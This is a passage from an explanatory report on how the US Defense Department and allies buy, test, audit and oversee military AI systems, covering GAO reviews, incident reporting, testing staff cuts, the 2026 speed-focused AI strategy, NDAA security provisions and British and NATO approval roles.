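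Only four of the 13 acquisitions were military, and GAO cautions that its sample doesn't represent all federal AI purchases. Some teams did learn from experience, as Maven's officials did with their contracts. But the policy gap affected the whole Department of Defense. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to require officials to collect lessons and submit them to a shared government repository. That should help buyers write better contracts, though it wouldn't necessarily capture a missed truck or a near miss in the field.

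### The proposed reporting programme

A proposal in Congress would cover such events. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes subcommittee text from May 2026 that would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Later versions of the bill may have changed or dropped this text, so military AI programmes should check the final act before relying on any of its terms.

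The draft defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside approved limits, materially degrades performance or reliability in realistic conditions, or could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The last criterion covers near misses. It defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could affect the mission or the system's integrity. The patterned net could count as either, so the crew could report it without first deciding whether it was a reliability problem or an attack.

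One official would receive all the reports, look for trends and decide whether each case needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. The programme would also need a way to obtain logs and model information quickly. Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors who reported in good faith would be protected from punishment based on the report alone.

The draft is weaker on verification. It requires a written corrective plan only for department-wide cases, so a fault confined to one type of drone might not need a plan. When a plan is required, the department must validate only that the plan's measures "have been implemented" before use continues. Patriot's standby rule would have passed this check, because commanders had implemented it. A better rule would require a test showing that the measure prevents the original failure and does not cause a serious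 new one.

### Secrecy, blame, suppliers and rotation

Secrecy delays the publication of lessons. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 shootdown. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another Navy jet in December 2024, and the investigation became public about a year later. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes the findings. But slow publication doesn't prove that the armed forces were slow to share information internally. Officials briefed the Defense Science Board on the Patriot investigations from August 2003, over a year before the F/A-18 findings came out.

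Some lessons are easy to share without revealing secrets. Every Patriot crew could learn that "ready" can mean "fire" without seeing any radar data. A warning about a net that defeats the drone's detector is harder to share, because the enemy could learn from it that the net works. The programme could send units the instruction "treat a blank screen as weak evidence" and restrict the reason to people who need it. Public databases can't reliably substitute for these internal warnings. The AI Incident Database, which includes The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), wrongly attributes the missile that hit the Tornado to the US Air Force.

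Fear of blame can keep people from reporting failures. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who failed to stop the missile that hit the F/A-18. He attributes the recommendation to hindsight bias, because the crews had followed their training. Central Command took no disciplinary action. Protecting honest reports seems right, as long as it doesn't cover anyone who deliberately disables a safeguard or deletes a log.

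A supplier that expects competitors to use its failures against it has a good commercial reason to keep them private. Anduril's chief executive told Semafor that established rivals were looking for ways to knock the company down. The problem is worse when a fault lies in how two companies' products interact, as the source for the July collision suggested. If the products' clocks differ by two seconds, investigators may not be able to tell which system acted first. Contracts should therefore require synchronised logs and let the government share the relevant parts with every supplier involved.

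Units lose lessons through staff rotation even when everyone has been open about them. If a third of a unit's operators leave each year, only about 30% of those who saw an accident will remain after three years, and about 1% after 11 years, the time between Hawley's warning and the shoot-downs. Hawley reports that Patriot operators still didn't stay in their roles long enough to become truly proficient. A written report helps only if new operators read it. Adding the accident to the simulator and the regression tests is more dependable, because every new crew then trains on it and every new software version is tested against it.

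### Can organisations prevent such accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems have so many interacting parts, and leave so little time to intervene, that serious accidents, which he called "normal accidents", are inevitable. Researchers on high-reliability organisations, including Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, instead study groups that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews. These groups pay close attention to small errors and stay wary even when things are going well.

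The loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory well. Interference, a standby rule, an automatic mode and an ambiguous order combined within moments, and none of them alone would have destroyed the jet. But the poor IFF performance and excessive trust in the computer were familiar problems that a more attentive organisation could have corrected. The errors that continued in later tests don't show which theory is right, because the Army added lessons to its courses without giving crews the longer training and experience that the second theory calls for.

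The choice affects what a programme should repair. If a drone's marks trigger a weapon within seconds, even a wary operator has little chance to intervene, and the programme should add a delay or remove the connection. If an analyst has several minutes and access to the original video, better training and reporting may be enough. Hawley doubts that the wary approach is easy to adopt, partly because some high-reliability groups had to develop cultures that put them at odds with their parent organisations.

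### Rapid feedback in Ukraine

Developers can find and fix failures much faster when they work beside the units that use their equipment, as the war in Ukraine shows. According to Chomsky, Anduril says its engineers have been in Ukraine almost continuously, watching how systems behave, collecting data, installing updates and checking the results. Early in the war, electronic warfare reduced many drones' effective hit rates to 10% to 15%. Anduril says Ukrainian feedback led it to substantially redesign its Ghost reconnaissance drone, and that the new version met performance standards in Ukraine and in US government tests.

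This is the company's own account, and the evidence from users is mixed. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* cites Ukrainian complaints that Ghost struggled against Russian jamming. TechCrunch reports that soldiers in Ukraine's SBU security service stopped using Altius in 2024 after drones crashed and missed their targets. But DroneXL (2025) reports that Britain's defence ministry said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with Altius, while Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing state secrets. Different services may well have had different experiences.

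Rapid feedback is valuable because the enemy changes its jamming faster than a normal acquisition programme can respond. But it also means that some testing happens at the front line, where soldiers are exposed to faults that a longer test might have found. Frequent updates also make it difficult to learn what worked. Suppose a drone hits its target 15% of the time and an update doubles this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a unit needs about 43 flights. At ten flights a week, that takes more than four weeks, during which a developer who releases weekly updates will have changed the software four times.

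Units can keep much of the speed by recording the software version, jamming conditions and result of every flight and combining their results each week. The records also have to reach other units and the government, or the lessons will stay with one supplier and the soldiers who happened to work with its engineers.

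## Checking whether the work is done

Most steps in building and running the drone produce a document, but a programme can have a complete set of documents for a drone that nobody has tested properly. The test report may describe an older version of the detector, or the monitoring plan may name an engineer who has left. A reviewer, such as an auditor or the general who has to accept the drone, therefore needs to compare the documents with the equipment and with what people actually do.

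### Documents and questions

A good first check starts in the hangar. The reviewer picks some drones at random, computes the fingerprint of the model file on each and asks for the test report with the same fingerprint. If 20 of the army's 200 drones carry an untested version, checking ten has a 66% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 20 has an 89% chance. The reviewer can then ask for these documents:

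| Document | Question | Sign of mere paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Which result would have made the army reject the drone? | Nobody can name one |
| Data records | Who labelled this image, and who checked the label? | The records describe the collection but no single image |
| Test report | How many attempts were there, and what did the detector miss? | Only the last, successful test appears |
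| Red-team report | How much time and access did the team have? | The report just calls the system "secure" |
| Approval | Which test result led to each limit on use? | Another system's approval has the same limits |
| Alarm log | What did someone do after the last alarm? | The log is empty |
| Failure reports | Which repair failed its first retest? | Every repair worked |
| Waivers | Who waived which requirement, and until when? | The waiver has no end date |

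A genuine record of checks usually includes some bad results. The region-by-region checks described earlier should raise a false alarm in about two rounds out of three. If the programme runs them monthly and the regions are independent, the chance of a year without an alarm is less than one in 200,000. A log with no alarms for a year almost certainly means the monitor is off, someone has raised the thresholds, or nobody is recording the alarms.

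Some questions need a demonstration. The reviewer can time a crew returning a drone to the previous version of its detector, or ask an analyst which limits currently apply. The analyst may check the screen for the answer, but if she has never heard of the limits, they are not restraining anyone. The reviewer should also ask when an official last refused something and what happened next.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

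GAO, the US government's auditor, asked some similar questions in a review published on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that GAO surveyed ten officials involved in ten projects. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. GAO compared the projects with six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 DoD memo, which stress oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies.

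Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

A team that has identified risks has at least looked for them, so the first result isn't necessarily bad. A reviewer might worry more about the other four projects. The answers on monitoring are more troubling because programmes have to plan for it early. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were in early stages, so their teams may not have reached that decision yet. She also pointed out that the memo is not a department instruction, so a project can depart from the tenets without breaking a binding rule.

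Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are among DoD's more than 300 AI projects. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the ten as selected use cases, so even that range may not apply. It also reports that most had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets.

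### The responsible-AI office

The teams told GAO that more access to expertise would help, but the office that should provide it has few people. The Responsible AI Division, part of DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in DoD's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, although the count doesn't reflect their importance.

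The division also runs a council where different parts of DoD can compare problems. It stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't resume until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO they had difficulties during the gap that working together could have eased. The council still had no charter defining its duties or how often it should meet. DoD agreed to issue a charter and address the staffing, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

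War on the Rocks adds that the office began building clearer testing processes in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to in-person work. A programme that asks the office for help may have to wait, so the reviewer should find out who answered the programme's technical questions.

### Cuts at the operational test office

DOT&E provides a more independent check, but it has lost staff too. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered a reorganisation that cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 were filled at the time. The office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

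GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, concluded that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Military Times gives the previous year's total as 265. Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before DOT&E removed 90 programmes, but the Military Times account fits better with earlier lists, which never had fewer than 237 programmes between fiscal 2021 and 2024.

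On those figures, the office went from 2.5 programmes per filled civilian post to about 3.8 per position, even though its list had shrunk by a third. This is a rough measure of workload, because the totals include administrative staff but leave out military staff and contractors. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO they had received more programmes, some outside their expertise. They pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, which would matter for a drone whose radio link an enemy can jam. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

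The effect on AI systems in particular is unclear. One of the two directorates that closed dealt with emerging technologies, but DOT&E also created a cyber unit and staffed it faster than most of the office. Under section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 defence law, the secretary can't eliminate certain cyber red teams, which support operational testing by carrying out attacks, without first giving Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

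GAO identified a risk but reported no case of troops receiving a weapon with a hidden fault. Its auditors examined staffing data and interviewed officials. The action officers have an obvious interest in opposing cuts to their own office, but they are also best placed to know which tests they no longer have time to read. DoD expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year, and GAO found that it had streamlined some processes.

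A programme can also miss this check because of how DoD buys it. In February 2026, DOT&E's list included only 15 of the roughly 110 active efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, a route for buying weapons quickly. Action officers warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law otherwise requires. A reviewer should therefore ask which route the programme took before assuming that DOT&E has seen it.

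### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January, eight months after cutting DOT&E, Hegseth signed an AI strategy that makes speed a central aim. In it, the Department of War (2026) tells its AI office to arrange a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The ability to do this becomes a primary criterion for buying models, though DoD doesn't have to field every new one. The strategy doesn't specify what testing a model needs in those 30 days.

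It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the official in charge of research and engineering. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that DoD made for itself, but not operational or live-fire tests that Congress has written into law. Much of the work that would protect the drone is not required by statute, because DoD's manual on operational testing of AI is the department's own policy, and the Tailoring Guide and test Guidebook are only guidance.

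Under the strategy, officials who deny the AI office's requests for data must justify the denial within seven days. The board, by contrast, doesn't have to give written reasons for a waiver, set an end date or tell the testers. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 law requires DoD to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, and to state the reasons and expected duration. The drone programme could sensibly record the same details for any waiver.

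The strategy's priority projects report monthly on how fast they deploy. DoD will also fund or drop AI tools based mainly on usage and mission impact. The strategy doesn't define "mission impact", which could include how often a tool's output was right. If accuracy isn't measured, a detector that reaches every unit quickly and draws thousands of users could look successful even when half of its detections are wrong.

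### The case for speed

Hegseth argues in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also said that DoD now treats barriers in testing and authorisation as operational risks.

In the drone example, suppose analysts find 70% of vehicles by eye and 95% with the detector. With 300 missions a month and 20 vehicles in each, every month spent waiting for the detector means 1,500 more missed vehicles. War on the Rocks reports that a single authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, by which time a supplier may have replaced its model several times. People who lack an approved tool may also use an unapproved one, and Congress has told DoD to assess that risk.

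But a new detector may also be worse than what it replaces. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has an unknown fault and finds only 50% of vehicles, and that analysts rely on it instead of searching for themselves. The army then misses 1,200 more vehicles a month than it would without the detector. A one-month test that reliably finds the fault is worth the delay if

0.2 × 1,200 × *T* > 0.8 × 1,500

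Here *T* is the number of months the army would take to notice the fault in service. The left side is the expected benefit of the test, and the right side is the expected loss from withholding a good detector for a month. The two sides are equal when *T* is five.

If the army has good monitoring, it could notice a fall to 50% within days, so it should probably give the detector to analysts straight away. Without monitoring, the fault could last all winter, so the army should wait for the test. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey could not confirm such monitoring.

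The calculation also counts every missed vehicle equally and leaves out false marks and any net that an enemy is saving for a major battle. If the marks cue a weapon, a false one could lead to a strike on a farmer, which detecting the fault quickly would not undo.

### The case against compressed testing

War on the Rocks accepts that DoD needed to remove many of the old barriers but argues against compressing tests to meet a 30-day deadline. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators will learn not to trust it and will stop using it, so DoD won't get much benefit from having fielded it quickly.

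This is a prediction, though there is one reported example, in which Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Altius after crashes. The same commentary also warns that fluent answers with precise coordinates may lead operators to trust a model too much. Test results help with both problems if operators see them, because the results show which outputs deserve trust.

Thirty days is enough for some useful tests. The 300 runs suggested earlier for the brigade's agent would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. Two reviewers who split the logs and spent half an hour on each one would need about two working weeks. That leaves roughly two weeks for security checks and repairs, which is not enough time to also write the scenarios or hold an exercise with real officers. The deadline is much more realistic if the scenarios, test computers and reviewers are ready before the supplier releases the model.

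War on the Rocks argues that neither DoD's Responsible AI Division nor its operational test office (DOT&E) has the capacity to evaluate generative AI independently at the necessary scale. It also notes that the presidential memorandum of 5 June lists assurance among its four main aims but names no office to do the work and directs no money to it.

Involving testers earlier also saves time. GAO recommended in December 2025 that DoD and the services include testers in their acquisition strategies, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. DoD agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. For the drone, a tester at the first planning meeting could have asked for uncompressed recordings, which would have saved weeks of repeat flights later.

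### What Congress ordered

Congress has also told DoD to write more rules. The fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, enacted on 18 December 2025, has three main sections on the security and assessment of AI.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) calls for a cybersecurity policy for AI across the Department of Defense (DoD). The policy must cover threats such as prompt injection, stolen or altered models, and model files that carry malicious code. DoD must also review how well its current practices work. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a security framework for contractors that develop, host or store AI for DoD. The framework is to cover training data, parameters and source code, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems.

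U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team under the chief digital and AI officer to develop a common framework for assessing models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation and security requirements.

| Section | What DoD must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Put the security policy into effect | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on its review of current practice | 31 August 2026 |
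| 1513 | Update Congress on the contractor framework | 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Choose organisations to lead on particular uses of AI | 1 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

By December 2026 the first four deadlines had passed, but it is unclear what DoD had delivered. The reports and briefings go to congressional committees, and none of the three sections requires DoD to publish them. In July, Basumallik and colleagues listed the June deadlines for sections 1513 and 1533 but didn't report whether DoD had met them. They found no public sign that DoD had set up a separate AI committee due by April, but they caution that the law doesn't require DoD to announce this either. The lack of public announcements is therefore weak evidence that DoD missed a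 deadline. A reviewer inside DoD should ask for the section 1512 policy, and an outside reviewer can ask the armed services committees what they have received.

Even full compliance would leave gaps. Section 1513 sets a deadline for the update but not for the contractor framework itself. Under section 1533, a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. Maven easily meets that threshold, but a drone detector used by 80 analysts does not, even if its marks guide weapons. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. They also note that Congress set no performance thresholds and that suppliers will release many new models before the first assessments are due.

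The law leaves the dispute over speed unresolved. Section 1513 requires the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of better security. Basumallik and colleagues expect DoD to favour speed, given the January strategy, and want Congress to check that the department takes the security risks seriously. The draft law for fiscal 2027 also contains both aims. An outline from the House Armed Services Committee lists a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models alongside the proposed incident-reporting programme.

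### Contractor certification

Section 1513 directs DoD to build on its existing security frameworks where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information on their own computers. Its first phase began in November 2025 and relies mainly on contractors assessing themselves. From 10 November 2026, a second phase would have required many of them to pass an audit by an accredited outside company.

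DoD suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026. Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that some small and medium-sized suppliers faced compliance costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an audit, and were reconsidering defence work. A task force had 60 days, until around 11 September, to recommend changes. On 31 August, SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported that the review was still under way. Buyers should check for a later decision before writing a contract.

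The suspension removes the outside audit, but Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* explains that contractors with the relevant clause must still protect the information with the security controls in a NIST standard, report cyber incidents and preserve images of affected systems. DoD will also carry out some assessments itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

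For the drone, the company that labels the 10,000 winter images might now assess its own security, although it has a commercial reason to pass itself. The army could inspect the company if the contract allows it, perhaps at lower cost than a full certification. The army would need to inspect the labels either way, because CMMC covers how companies protect information. A company that passed an outside audit could still have labelled trucks as background or supplied a model with a backdoor.

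### Who may refuse in Britain and NATO

In the United States, several officials can refuse approval, each on different grounds. An authorising official can withhold an authorisation to operate (ATO), and senior officials can turn down an autonomous weapon. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) can reject a test plan and report to Congress that a weapon doesn't work, but doesn't decide whether the armed forces use it.

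Britain relies more on named senior officers. Under the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, the main defence organisations each appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how the organisation applies the policy. Projects must assess their ethical risks, and more serious risks need higher-level approval. This makes it easier for an outsider to find out who accepted a risk, although that officer works for the organisation that wants the system.

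The ministry also has a regulator, the Defence Safety Authority, which is separate from the armed services' chains of command and can order a unit to stop an unsafe activity. It could ground a drone that might crash into a village. It might not act against a detector that misses trucks, because that is mainly a mission failure rather than a safety hazard. The same gap exists in the US rules on who accepts risk.

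NATO leaves most of these decisions to its members, which own most of the alliance's weapons and approve them under national rules. The allies agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and later created a Data and AI Review Board to help apply them. The board can advise a member but can't stop it from fielding a system. NATO has more control over its own networks, which need security accreditation, similar to an ATO, before they can handle classified information.

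Suppose a British unit wants to send the drone's marks to a NATO headquarters. The headquarters' security staff can refuse the connection, but they may have no right to see the British test flights. Before its officers rely on the marks, the headquarters should ask Britain for the test report, the model's fingerprint and the current limits on use. If Britain won't provide these, the headquarters should refuse the marks.
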